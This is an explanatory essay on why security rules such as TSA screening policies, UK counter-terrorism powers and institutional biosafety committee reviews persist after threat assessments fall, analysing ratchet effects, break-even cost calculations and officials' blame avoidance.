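# Why security restrictions persist after threat assessments decline

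## What a ratchet in security rules is, and how to tell one from a rule that is still needed

Security restrictions limit what people may do, carry, publish or study, in order to make an attack or a serious accident less likely or less harmful. Examples include airport screening, police powers to hold terrorism suspects without charge, and licences for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Governments often adopt such rules after a disaster or a near miss, and critics have long complained that they are slower to remove them, so that a rule stays in place after officials judge the danger smaller. This pattern is called a ratchet, after the toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. Some writers use the French word for the catch, *cliquet*. Malmö University's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025) gives the common form of the thesis, that governments across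 Europe rarely reverse anti-terrorism laws, even when the threat changes.

The American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) objected in *Accommodating Emergencies* that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that would let government powers rise and then stop them from falling. They thought that long-run changes in technology and population more plausibly explain the growth of executive power than a string of emergencies does, and that people who worry about the ratchet tend to overlook opposing trends, such as the rise of individual rights. They also doubted that a ratchet, if one existed, would be bad. Part of this disagreement is about evidence, but a good part of it comes from people using the word "ratchet" for several different patterns.

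### Three conditions

A ratchet in security rules is a pattern in which rules tighten when a threat rises but do not loosen to the same degree when it falls, for reasons other than the merits of the rules. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The threat assessment fell. (A threat assessment is a stated judgement of how likely an attack or accident is and how much harm it would do.)
2. The rule did not loosen to match.
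3. The reason was not the rule's merits.

Looser definitions leave out the condition about merits. Austen Givens's *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013) describes the ratchet effect as a one-way change in a legal variable that becomes entrenched and can then repeat itself. The possible causes he lists include anti-terrorism laws staying because they work and politicians refusing to repeal a law for fear that an attack will soon follow. Only the second is a problem worth fixing, and a definition that covers both will make ratchets look far more common than they are.

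It can be hard to establish whether a threat assessment has fallen, though sometimes the drop is clear. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, recount that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, US intelligence put the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the country at up to 5,000, and that by 2005 the FBI and other agencies reported that they had not found one true sleeper cell. They also searched US Department of Homeland Security documents for any statement of how likely an attack was, and found words like "high", "imminent" and "persistent" but no numbers. If an agency never states a probability, nobody outside it can tell whether it has lowered its estimate.

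In Britain, the first condition holds if the threat is judged by deaths, but not if it is judged by the official threat level. According to Blackbourn's *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties*, by 2010 the only person international terrorism had killed in the country since the London bombings of 2005 was one of the attackers at Glasgow airport. Yet the Law Gazette reports Amnesty's complaint that the published threat level has been "substantial" since August 2006, which makes every counter-terror measure look permanently necessary. The people who set that level may not want to be the ones who lower it, so there can be a ratchet in the assessment itself, and a test that takes the assessment at face value will miss it.

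### Working out whether a rule still pays

Deciding whether the merits explain a rule's survival takes some standard of merit. Vermeule (2008) compares real legislatures with a rational one, which revises its view of the risk as the evidence warrants and hands out powers accordingly. For a rule with a known cost, that comparison comes down to one multiplication, which Mueller and Stewart write as:

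benefit = (probability of a successful attack) × (losses in the attack) × (reduction in risk)

The probability here is the chance of a successful attack if the rule were not there.

In an invented example, a security rule costs $50 million a year and removes 20% of the expected loss from an attack that would cost $100 billion. The rule's yearly benefit is $20 billion times the yearly chance of the attack, so it breaks even when that chance is 0.25%, or one in 400.

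| Yearly chance of attack without the rule | Expected yearly loss | What the rule saves a year | Saving minus cost | Share of the loss a $50 million rule must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $200 million | +$150 million | 5% |
| 0.25% | $250 million | $50 million | 0 | 20% |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $20 million | −$30 million | 50% |

The table shows what it means to loosen a rule to match the threat. If the assessed chance drops from 1% to 0.3%, the threat has shrunk by more than two thirds, but the rule should stay as it is because it still saves $60 million and costs $50 million. If the chance falls to 0.2%, the rule saves only $40 million and should be removed, or at least made cheaper. Critics who expect rules to shrink in proportion to the threat will therefore mistake some needed rules for ratchets. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reversing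 a decision, which can justify keeping a rule that saves somewhat less than it costs.

*Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, by LaTourrette and Willis (2007) of RAND, a US policy research institute, examines a proposal to require people entering the United States by land from nearby countries to show a passport or similar card. The versions under consideration cost between $260 million and $520 million a year. Nobody knew how much terrorism the rule would prevent, so LaTourrette and Willis calculated how much it would have to prevent to justify its cost, dividing the yearly cost by the expected yearly loss from terrorism. A model built for insurers put that loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, so the version the border agency preferred had to remove 7% to 13% of the country's terrorism risk. When they halved the assessed loss, the requirement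 doubled to between 14% and 26%. When a threat assessment falls, an unchanged rule therefore has to remove a larger share of the remaining risk to justify its cost. The method cannot show whether the rule does so, as LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge. Their insurance model left out government property and casualties among people who were not at work, so the true loss was probably higher and the requirement lower.

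The result also depends heavily on what the analyst believes about the worst case. Mueller and Stewart applied their formula to the $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on homeland security above the 2001 level. They assumed, generously, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. To pay for itself, it would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year that would each have caused $100 million in losses, and they concluded that the spending was excessive. But their table also includes a nuclear explosion in a large city, with a loss of $5 trillion. In that case, the spending loses $53 billion a year if the annual chance of the explosion is 1%, and gains $150 billion a year if the chance is 10%. People who disagree about that probability will disagree about the whole programme, even if neither side is captured, cowardly or lazy.

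### Other reasons why a rule stays

The simplest alternative to a ratchet as an explanation is that the threat did not fall, or fell only from its peak. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) discusses a point made by the pair's critic Mark Tushnet, that a crisis provides information. Before September 2001, airlines planned for hijackers who wanted to live and could not fly the plane. The attacks proved both assumptions wrong. A rule that corrects such a mistake should outlast the panic, and the years before the scare are then the wrong baseline for judging whether the rules have been relaxed enough.

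The rule may also be what keeps the threat low. People observe the chance of attack with the rule in force, but whether to keep the rule depends on the chance without it. Suppose the chance without the invented rule is 0.3%, and the rule stops one attack in five. Observers will see a chance of 0.24%, compare it with the 0.25% threshold, and scrap a rule that was worth keeping. Stronger rules distort the picture more. One that stops 95% of attacks makes a 1% danger look like 0.05%. However, defenders of a useless rule can make the same argument, and a decade with few attacks is consistent with both explanations. Other evidence can help distinguish them, such as foiled plots, the experience of places that never adopted the rule, or tests in which inspectors try to get past it.

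A rule may stay because it serves another purpose, and that can be a good reason to keep it. Givens points out that the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed against al-Qaeda, also helps the police share intelligence about domestic groups such as the Animal Liberation Front. If the invented rule also prevented $35 million a year of ordinary crime, it would be worth keeping even at a 0.1% chance of attack, because it would save $55 million and cost $50 million. An honest defence of this kind adds up the benefits from all the purposes and compares the total with the full cost, rather than finding a new purpose each time the old one no longer applies.

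Rules also persist through neglect, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* traces to incentives. Agencies would rather not advertise old failures, and firms that have already paid to adapt do not want the rules reopened. Agencies also don't think about how to measure a rule's results until it is in force. Mueller and Stewart give a security example. When Congress's audit office asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every container bound for the United States, the department agreed that one would be useful but said it would burden its resources. Even a compulsory review can be brief. Blackbourn found that when Britain's powers to restrict terrorism suspects came up for renewal in 2016, the Commons committee spent 32 minutes on them and the Lords 17.

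A rule that persists through neglect technically meets the third condition, since neglect isn't a merit of the rule. But if nobody tightens the rule when the threat rises either, it is inert rather than a ratchet. Neglect amounts to a ratchet when a scare reliably prompts people to review a rule and good news doesn't. Where nobody is resisting a change, a scheduled review might be enough to fix the problem.

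### Powers, organisations and habits

A security rule can persist as a legal power, as an organisation with its staff and budget, or as a working practice, and one of these can last without the others. In *Government Growth*, the economic historian Robert Higgs makes a similar distinction for government as a whole, describing its size, scope and power to coerce as growing at different rates.

Britain after 2010 shows how much the distinction matters. The new government had promised to roll back state intrusion, and it did remove some powers. In January 2011 it let the 28-day limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge lapse to 14 days, but it also drafted a bill that could bring the 28 days back in an emergency. Parliament repealed control orders, which had let the Home Secretary restrict a suspect's movements, and replaced them with a slightly milder regime that lacked the power to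 move suspects away from their homes. In 2015 it restored that power. A count of statutes would record the end of control orders as a repeal, though for suspects living under the restrictions it was closer to a revision.

Practices can last without a rule. Airline passengers have paid more attention to one another since 2001, and Mueller and Stewart note that passengers and crew overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners in 2001 and 2009 without help from the costly new screening. A legislature could not repeal that habit, which costs taxpayers nothing. An organisation can also survive losing any one of its powers by finding other work.

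### Why a list of survivors proves little

Most arguments for the ratchet consist of examples of rules that are still in force, which introduces selection bias. If legislatures adopted 100 rules after an attack and dropped 80 of them over ten years, a writer who then looked for post-attack rules would find the remaining 20, each with an account of how it outlived its purpose, and might never hear of the others. Malmö University's claim that reversals are rare may be true, but a collection of surviving laws could not establish it.

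A fair test for a ratchet would start with every rule adopted after a scare, note when the threat assessment behind each one fell, and count how many were loosened afterwards. The result would also depend on when the study ended. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of US state regulation during COVID-19, reports a "ratcheting" of restrictions, which grew by 0.41% from 2019 to 2020 and 0.72% from 2020 to 2021. Those figures are evidence of tightening, but they stop while the pandemic was still going, so they cannot show what the states did once it receded. Britain loosened its rules in 2012 and added new restrictions in 2015, so a study's conclusion would depend on which year it stopped. The rise of Islamic State had increased the threat in between, so much of that sequence looks like rules following the threat both down and up.

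Counting repeals can lead to the opposite mistake, because the count overstates how far a government has loosened its security rules if it includes laws that came back under another name.

### The proposed mechanisms

Posner and Vermeule reasonably asked for a mechanism, and there are now several candidates. The most familiar is blame asymmetry, in which an official suffers more from harm that follows loosening a rule than she gains from the burdens that loosening removes. Local review bodies, such as the institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) that review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at US research institutions, may lean towards caution because delay falls on the researcher. A compliance industry, the firms and professionals paid to help others meet a rule or to check that they do, has an income to defend and may find itself allied with people who support the rule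 on moral grounds. Once agencies and programmes have staff and a budget, they may be unlikely to be ended in any given year, whatever their evaluations find. Governments may also give back only some of the powers they take in a crisis, a thesis associated with Higgs.

Each of these could apply to rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and biology, which are the company safeguards, laws and funding conditions meant to stop AI systems or their users from contributing to biological weapons. The rules rest on estimates of uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools such as internet search. Those estimates are uncertain, and each new model or experiment can move them in either direction. The break-even calculation is least stable here because the possible loss is enormous and its yearly chance is unknown. The rules are also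 new, so whoever writes them can still decide what evidence would count as a fall in the threat and who would have to act on it.

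## Blame and career risk for officials who relax security rules

If an attack follows the relaxation of a security rule, people will remember which official signed the order, whereas if nothing happens, those freed from the rule save a little time or money and soon forget about it. This blame asymmetry can lead officials to leave rules alone even when they privately think the danger has shrunk. Political scientists first developed the idea to explain how politicians handle unpopular decisions of any kind.

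### Why blame weighs more than credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a reform gives one group of voters $100 each and takes $100 each from another group of the same size, the losers are more likely to remember it on election day. Politicians therefore try to keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to someone else, or switch sides once opinion has turned. Weaver added that they will even give up discretion over a policy that could have earned them credit. For a minister responsible for an old security rule, the easiest of these strategies is to never ask for a review.

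Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game*, extended the argument from politicians to public organisations at every level. He sorted the ways of avoiding blame into three families. Presentational strategies include winning the argument, changing the subject and keeping a low profile. Agency strategies concern who holds responsibility, and policy strategies concern what the organisation does and how. One of Hood's questions about agency, whether to choose or to inherit, is central to why security rules persist. After an attack, an official who kept an inherited rule can point to established procedure, while one who removed it has made a choice of her own. Hood thought blame had some value because it can help to establish who was responsible. Officials who expected no blame might drop useful rules carelessly.

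Negativity bias alone does not explain why security rules would stay tight. Queues, searches and lost privacy are losses too, so voters who hate losses should punish politicians who impose them. The explanation also has to assume that an attack is a single vivid loss that people can trace to a decision, while the burden of a rule is small for each person, spread across many people and hard to blame on anyone. That seems right for many security rules but not all.

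### The official's choice, worked through

Take again the invented $50 million rule, which stops one attack in five and which the public gains from dropping when the yearly chance of attack is below 0.25%. Now suppose that one official decides, and that she weighs only her own career. Dropping the rule earns her 0.2 units of credit. If an attack follows within five years, there is a 0.8 chance that the blame lands on her, and it then costs her 100 units. She drops the rule if

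credit > (career loss) × (chance of blame) × (years) × (yearly chance of attack)

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 100 × 0.8 × 5 = 400 times the yearly chance of attack. Credit of 0.2 exceeds that only when the yearly chance is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. (Multiplying by five years slightly overstates the chance of at least one attack, but at such low probabilities the error is tiny.)

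Between 0.05% and 0.25%, she keeps a rule that costs the public more than it saves. At 0.1%, for example, dropping it would bring her 0.2 units of credit against an expected loss of 0.4 units. Her caution costs the public $30 million a year, or $150 million over the five years. She may be diligent and agree with every figure in the threat assessment.

Her threshold is a fifth of the public's because the rule stops only one attack in five, but people would blame her for every attack after she drops it. If an inquiry could reliably identify the attacks the rule would have stopped, and people blamed her only for those, her expected loss would shrink to 80 times the yearly chance of an attack. She would then drop the rule when that chance was below 0.25%, as the public would want. The exact match between her threshold and the public's depends on the numbers chosen here, but the factor of five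 does not.

The distortion is therefore worst for the least effective rules. If a rule stopped only one attack in 100, the public would gain from dropping it whenever the yearly chance of an attack was below 5%. The official would still gain only below 0.05%, because her blame does not depend on how well the rule worked.

If people also blamed an official, with the same 0.8 chance, for an attack that happened while the rule was in force, keeping the rule would no longer be safe for her, and her threshold for relaxing it would again rise to 0.25%. People blame officials more for relaxing a rule than for keeping it because they don't treat keeping it as a decision.

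### What the studies measured

Nobody has measured an official's career loss in these units, but there is evidence that public managers knowingly choose worse options to protect themselves. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 950 managers in a public administration. It counted a decision as defensive when managers thought one option was best for the organisation but deliberately chose a second-best option to protect themselves from negative consequences. On average, the managers said 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the previous 12 months had been defensive, and such decisions were widespread at every level of the hierarchy. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) links the behaviour to a negative error culture and a lack of open communication.

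A quarter of important decisions is a lot, and the managers had some reason to understate it. But the survey covers one administration and relies on self-report. It also counts a decision as defensive whether a manager keeps a pointless rule for fear of an accident or drops a useful one because her superiors want shorter queues.

A later experiment suggests that the problem depends on the workplace. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive choices when they had both low psychological safety, meaning they feared punishment for speaking up or making mistakes, and a leader who did not seem authentic. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. As a first estimate, the researchers put the cost of missed opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue. In *Defensive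 Administration*, Battini and Decarolis study the same behaviour partly through data on officials' insurance, which avoids relying on what managers say about themselves.

The other half of the theory concerns voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined US data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. This fits the idea that people judge officials on events they can see and ignore the harm that was prevented.

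Healy and Malhotra's results support the ratchet explanation less than they first appear to. If voters don't reward prevention, politicians have little reason to adopt a security rule before an attack and not much reason to keep one afterwards. The ratchet explanation depends on voters punishing officials for removing protection, which Healy and Malhotra did not measure.

Later work disputes even the finding about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters were more interested in preparedness funding than earlier research had suggested. Legislators typically assume that voters are less interested. If legislators misjudge voters on this, officials may also fear blame that voters would never assign for loosening a security rule, and that fear would still keep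 the rule in place.

Evidence on welfare cuts has also challenged Weaver's theory. Researchers long assumed that cutting benefits was electorally dangerous, but *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk* (Wenzelburger, 2014) pointed to newer findings that voters did not systematically punish governments that did it. This result may not apply to security rules, because welfare cuts impose a certain, moderate loss, while loosening a security rule risks a rare catastrophe. It is still a warning that a plausible argument about blame can fail when tested against election results.

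Regulators who license products face a similar choice. If a drug regulator approves a harmful medicine, the victims can be identified and have doctors and lawyers to support their claims. If it delays a good one, most of the people who die waiting never learn that it would have saved them. Local biosafety committees are in a similar position when they review experiments. The argument for this incentive is persuasive, but it doesn't establish how much good work regulators delay. *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* offers some related historical evidence. It follows US government policy on asbestos from the 1920s through the 1980s and describes Congress moving from seeking credit to avoiding blame as the subject became a liability. The paper covers only one product, and it concerns legislators rather than the regulators who sign approvals.

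### Small knives, 2013

In March 2013, John Pistole, head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, tried to loosen a rule that dated from the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the travel news site Skift, his plan was to let passengers carry knives with blades of up to 2.36 inches (six centimetres), along with hockey sticks, golf clubs and billiard cues, from 25 April.

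Pistole argued that the danger had changed. *TSA rethinks its approach to airline safety* (Venteicher, 2013) quotes him telling a House subcommittee, "These are not things that terrorists are intending to use." Plotters since 2001 had turned to nonmetallic explosives. The September 11 hijackers did use small knives, but airlines were later required to install locked cockpit doors. The Los Angeles Times' *TSA to continue prohibiting carry-on pocket knives on planes* reports his other reasons, which were that many foreign airlines allowed small knives and that confiscating them distracted screeners from more serious threats. Screeners at Los Angeles airport alone were confiscating about 1,400 pocket knives a month. Agencies rarely come this close to announcing that a particular threat has fallen and proposing to loosen a rule in response.

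The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *TSA Announces Delay in Knife Policy* (2013) records that 133 members of Congress wrote to urge him to withdraw the plan, complaining that the TSA had not formally consulted front-line workers or the Aviation Security Advisory Committee. A U.S. House of Representatives (2013) hearing on 11 April included statements from a transport workers' union, a senior vice president of Delta Air Lines and a pilots' group that opposed the change. The TSA postponed the change on 22 April, three days before it was due to start.

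Pistole was still defending the plan to allow small knives on planes on 2 June, when he said in a speech that a small pocketknife would not cause the "catastrophic failure of an aircraft". Security Magazine, which quotes the speech, also cites a poll in which 90% of likely voters wanted to keep the ban. Three days later he dropped the plan. HeraldNet's *TSA drops plan to allow small knives on planes* attributes the decision to fierce opposition from Congress and industry. Pistole said that dropping the plan would let the agency focus on other priorities, roughly the reason he had given for proposing it.

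This case does not quite fit the calculation. Pistole was willing to take the risk and stuck to his decision for three months, but he was blamed before any attack had happened, by people who had little to lose by objecting. Members of Congress took almost no risk by signing the letter, and it gave them cover if a passenger ever did use a knife. In the terms of the calculation, Pistole's credit for loosening the rule turned out to be negative, so no fall in the threat could have made the change worthwhile for him.

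The objectors also had an argument on the merits. Pistole's test was whether a knife could bring down an aircraft, but flight attendants work outside the locked cockpit door. If the ban also protects them from being stabbed, it still serves a purpose after the threat to the aircraft has declined. Without an estimate of how many such assaults the ban prevents, it is hard to say whether keeping it was an example of a ratchet. The TSA had revised the rest of the prohibited list several times in the previous decade, sometimes relaxing it, as when it removed common lighters in 2007.

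### Shoes, 2025

The requirement to remove shoes affected far more people. According to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025), the TSA introduced it in 2006, nearly five years after Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. Kristi Noem, who oversaw the TSA as Secretary of Homeland Security, ended it at every American airport on 8 July 2025, with immediate effect.

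Her department's announcement, TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised more hospitality and shorter waits. The rest of the statement, reproduced in K-LOVE's *Effective Immediately*, credited new technology and several layers of security, and presented the change as part of President Trump's "new Golden Age of American travel". Due (2025), in *DHS*, adds that officials wanted airports to run more efficiently before the World Cup and the Olympics. None of these reasons was that shoe bombs had become less likely.

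Better scanners could have justified the decision even if the threat had not fallen. If a machine can scan the inside of a shoe while the passenger is wearing it, taking the shoe off adds little security. In the break-even formula, the probability of attack stays the same, but the rule reduces risk by less. Dropping the rule would then be right, and the case would not be evidence of whether officials respond to lower threat assessments.

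The evidence that blame and career risk keep security rules in place is poor. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) mentions that some airports had introduced shoe scanners in earlier years, and Ali's *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (2025) notes that equipment might differ between airports. Yet the rule ended everywhere on the same day. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then sent undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026) reports the classified finding that TSA scanners could not effectively screen shoes. Outsiders know about the audit only through leaks and letters, so they cannot tell how often the tests failed.

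The TSA's earlier practice is a partial defence for relaxing the shoe rule. Since 2013, travellers who passed a background check to join its PreCheck programme had been allowed to keep their shoes on. The agency evidently thought the risk acceptable for people it had vetted, but that doesn't show it was acceptable for everyone else.

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department restricted a key audit finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, so the agency responsible for fixing the problem could not formally address it. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025 and had received no response by March 2026. Noem had meanwhile told lawmakers that the department had already implemented all of his recommendations, but he wrote that he had seen no evidence of this. A department spokesperson denied that she had ignored the findings, according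 to The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*.

Trump fired Noem on 5 March 2026, but the shoe rule was at most a small part of the reason. Lonsdorf (2026), in *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*, links the dismissal to bipartisan criticism of an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Accused of Jaw-Dropping ‘National Security’ Blunder* reports that the firing came days after she performed badly before Congress, where she faced criticism over a $220 million advertising campaign and her claims about the audit.

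In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth called the shoes-on policy a "reckless act" and demanded its reversal. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, has kept it. *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* (Price, 2026) reports that he told a House hearing in November 2026 that the change had never put anyone at risk. Because Mullin inherited the looser rule, keeping it is now the safer course for him. Restoring the old rule would mean longer queues and an admission that his department had made a mistake.

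So far, loosening the rule has brought critical letters, bad press and awkward questions. The theory predicts a large penalty only after an attack, and no attack has followed. If one did, the written warnings would make it much harder for anyone involved to avoid blame.

### When the asymmetry weakens

The invented official's threshold moves a long way when her circumstances change.

| Her circumstances | She drops the rule when the yearly chance of attack is below |
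|---|---|
| As first described | 0.05% |
| Five officials split the blame, and each gets full credit | 0.25% |
| She expects to be answerable for one year instead of five | 0.25% |
| Credit is 2 units instead of 0.2 | 0.5% |

Sharing a decision helps only if it dilutes blame more than credit. If five officials split both, each faces the original choice on a smaller scale and the threshold stays at 0.05%. Sharing also gives more people a chance to refuse. After the knife episode, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, advised the TSA to do more to consult interested groups before changing its list. An administrator who has those groups' agreement is much safer from blame, but in 2013 several of them would probably have refused. A law that expires on a set date also spreads responsibility, because it can lapse without any one official ordering it, as some US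 surveillance powers have.

Officials can gain by removing a burden that many people notice every day. Between two and three million passengers a day pass through American checkpoints, so ending the shoe rule brought instant thanks, including from the airlines. Few rules affect so many people. Officials who lift a terrorism suspect's curfew can't expect similar thanks, and an AI company's safety staff would get little public thanks for relaxing a safeguard on biology questions.

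Political credit can also lead an official to relax rules too readily. With 2 units of credit, the hypothetical official drops the rule at any chance below 0.5%, while the public would want it dropped only below 0.25%. Between those two levels, she removes a rule that is still worth keeping. Noem's decision may be an example, since it was popular, her party advertised it as an achievement, and the tests that cast doubt on it came afterwards.

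Officials don't always relax unpopular rules, however. The limit on liquids in hand luggage dates from 2006, like the shoe rule, and annoys the same passengers. When Noem ended the shoe rule, she hinted that liquids would be next, but AFAR's *After the 9/11 Attacks, the TSA Was Created* found travellers still complaining about the limit in September 2026.

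## Institutional biosafety committees and cautious local review

John Pistole had to answer for a rule that covered every airport in the country. In US laboratory safety, committees inside the universities, hospitals and companies that do the research make most of the decisions. Scientists often complain that these committees demand more than the risk justifies. If blame asymmetry affects committees as it does national officials, it could make them too strict with every experiment they review.

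### What the committees do

These committees, or IBCs, review experiments with DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together (recombinant) or made chemically (synthetic). Since 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, has required institutions it funds for such work to have a committee. The requirement covers all such work at the institution, whoever pays for it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) puts the number of committees in the thousands.

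A committee has at least five members, and at least two must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can speak for the surrounding community. In practice, these outsiders are often scientists or biosafety experts. Many institutions also employ a biological safety officer, who inspects laboratories and prepares the paperwork.

Reviews start from the germ's risk group and the laboratory's biosafety level. NIH sorts germs into four risk groups, from those that do not make healthy adults ill to those likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment is not usually available. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, each with stricter equipment and procedures than the one below. The researcher proposes a level for her experiment, and the committee approves it or asks for stricter precautions. According to a summary by Middle Tennessee State University (2026), the committee's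 approval is enough for most experiments that need review, but a few, such as work with genes for extremely potent toxins, also need NIH's approval.

If an institution breaks the guidelines, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for the offending project and for all other recombinant work there. It can also require its advance approval for every such project. One careless decision could therefore cost dozens of laboratories their grants.

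### Why a committee might be too strict

Suppose a researcher could do an experiment at biosafety level 2, but her committee is considering requiring level 3. Level 3 would cost her $200,000 and take several more months. It would cut the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, and an accident would do $10 million of harm. The upgrade is therefore worth 0.0008 × $10 million = $8,000 to the public, far less than it costs.

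The institution also risks losing grants. If NIH responded to one accident in ten by cutting off $500 million in grants, the upgrade would save the institution an expected 0.0008 × 0.1 × $500 million = $40,000. The researcher pays the $200,000, so a committee that thinks only of the institution will insist on level 3. The institution would refuse the upgrade if it had to pay for it, so the excess caution in this example depends on the researcher paying.

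Researchers can dispute the review of a project they have proposed. But a scientist who expects months of review may choose a different question, and then there is no file for the committee to reopen or complaint for NIH to answer. Excess caution of this kind would leave almost no record, so it is hard to prove or rule out.

The rules also favor higher containment. A committee can raise the containment level for an experiment on its own authority, but according to a comparison table from NIH (2026), it currently needs NIH's approval to lower the level for any project. This is the clearest support for the claim that local review is stricter than necessary, because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

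However, the same incentives can make a committee too lax. Suppose NIH cuts off funds after only one accident in 1,000, so the upgrade saves the institution just $400. Suppose also that the committee, whose members work alongside the researcher, counts her costs at 1% of their true value, or $2,000. It will then let her work at level 2, even if an accident would cause $1 billion of harm and the upgrade would be worth $800,000 to the public. Whether committees are too strict or too lax depends on how likely they think a penalty is and how much they care about their colleagues' time.

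### How long reviews take

Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* shows that, on the Bloomington campus in the year to June 2024, the ten new protocols that went to the full committee took a median of 57 days in total. The mean was 88 days, so a few took much longer. The biosafety officer handled 345 of the 375 reviews completed that year, and the largest group of these, amendments to existing protocols, took a median of four days.

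Other universities publish target review times rather than measured ones. UNC Charlotte's *IBC Review Processes* tells researchers to allow three to six weeks for work at biosafety levels 2 and 3, and UMass Dartmouth suggests 10 to 15 working days for a full review. In a survey described in Advarra's *Improving Study Activation Time for Gene Therapy Research*, many institutions said they had no specific measure of their committee's performance. Advarra sells biosafety review, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but if the survey is right, nobody knows the national average review time.

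These waits are long enough to annoy scientists but probably too short to stop much research, though Indiana's figures leave out anyone who decided not to apply. A slow review doesn't show that a committee is too cautious, because an understaffed committee will be slow whatever its members think about risk. *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, a national survey, suggests that understaffing is a cause. It found that 57% of institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86% for the committee on animal research and 85% for the one on human subjects.

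Most committees in the survey also reviewed biological hazards that NIH does not require them to review. NIH's guidelines cover engineered genetic material, so a dangerous natural strain can fall outside them. A committee that reviews work with such a strain may be filling a gap rather than overreaching.

Boston also requires a separate public committee to approve all research at the two highest biosafety levels, and the city council has 30 days to raise concerns about the riskiest projects. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) quotes Kate Mellouk, who ran research compliance at Boston University, as saying that the local rules did not necessarily make anyone safer and that the delays sometimes frustrated scientists. The council had never used its power to raise concerns. However, Mellouk was speaking for the institution under review, and the council's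 power may have made the university more careful in what it proposed.

### What human-subjects boards can tell us

A direct test would be to send the same protocol to many biosafety committees and compare their answers. The closest evidence comes from institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect research participants and often share an office with the biosafety committee.

*Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* examines approval times at the University of California, San Diego. Human studies that also needed biosafety review took a median of 118 days to get the institutional review board's approval, compared with 116 days for studies that needed radiation review and 120 for those that needed scientific review. These similar times probably reflect the complexity of the studies more than the work of any one committee. The comparison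 between campuses is more useful. One type of large trial went through a median of three additional reviews at San Diego and 0.9 at other campuses under the same university policy, so San Diego had evidently added caution of its own.

*Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* covers a network of medical centres that ran related genetics projects. The centres' boards took 11 to 90 business days to approve the projects, and the number of revisions ranged from none to 11. The projects were not identical, and the quickest approval followed several years of preliminary meetings with the board's leaders.

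Biosafety committees have much the same incentives as IRBs, since both protect an institution from federal sanctions while researchers bear the delay. But decisions probably vary less between biosafety committees than between IRBs. IRBs argue about ethics and the wording of consent forms, which no official scale settles, whereas biosafety committees start from NIH's risk groups. Their members can still disagree, and Undark's reporter watched those at New York Medical College debate whether a study with adeno-associated viruses belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. Variation between committees shows only that some of them are wrong, and those could be the lenient ones.

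### Committees that hardly met

There is better evidence that these committees are lax than that they are cautious. In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 committees for their meeting minutes, which they had to provide to the public on request. Many refused, and some committees did not seem to exist. Hammond told Undark that Utah State University, a centre for research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. A Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees rated fewer than 5% as giving the public "adequate" oversight, according to the UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*.

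Hammond was a campaigner, and a committee can be secretive and strict at the same time. But researchers who surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found problems unrelated to openness. The institutions that replied were probably the more diligent ones, yet many were not training their committee members, and many were approving research without the full committee, which NIH did not allow. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the committee.

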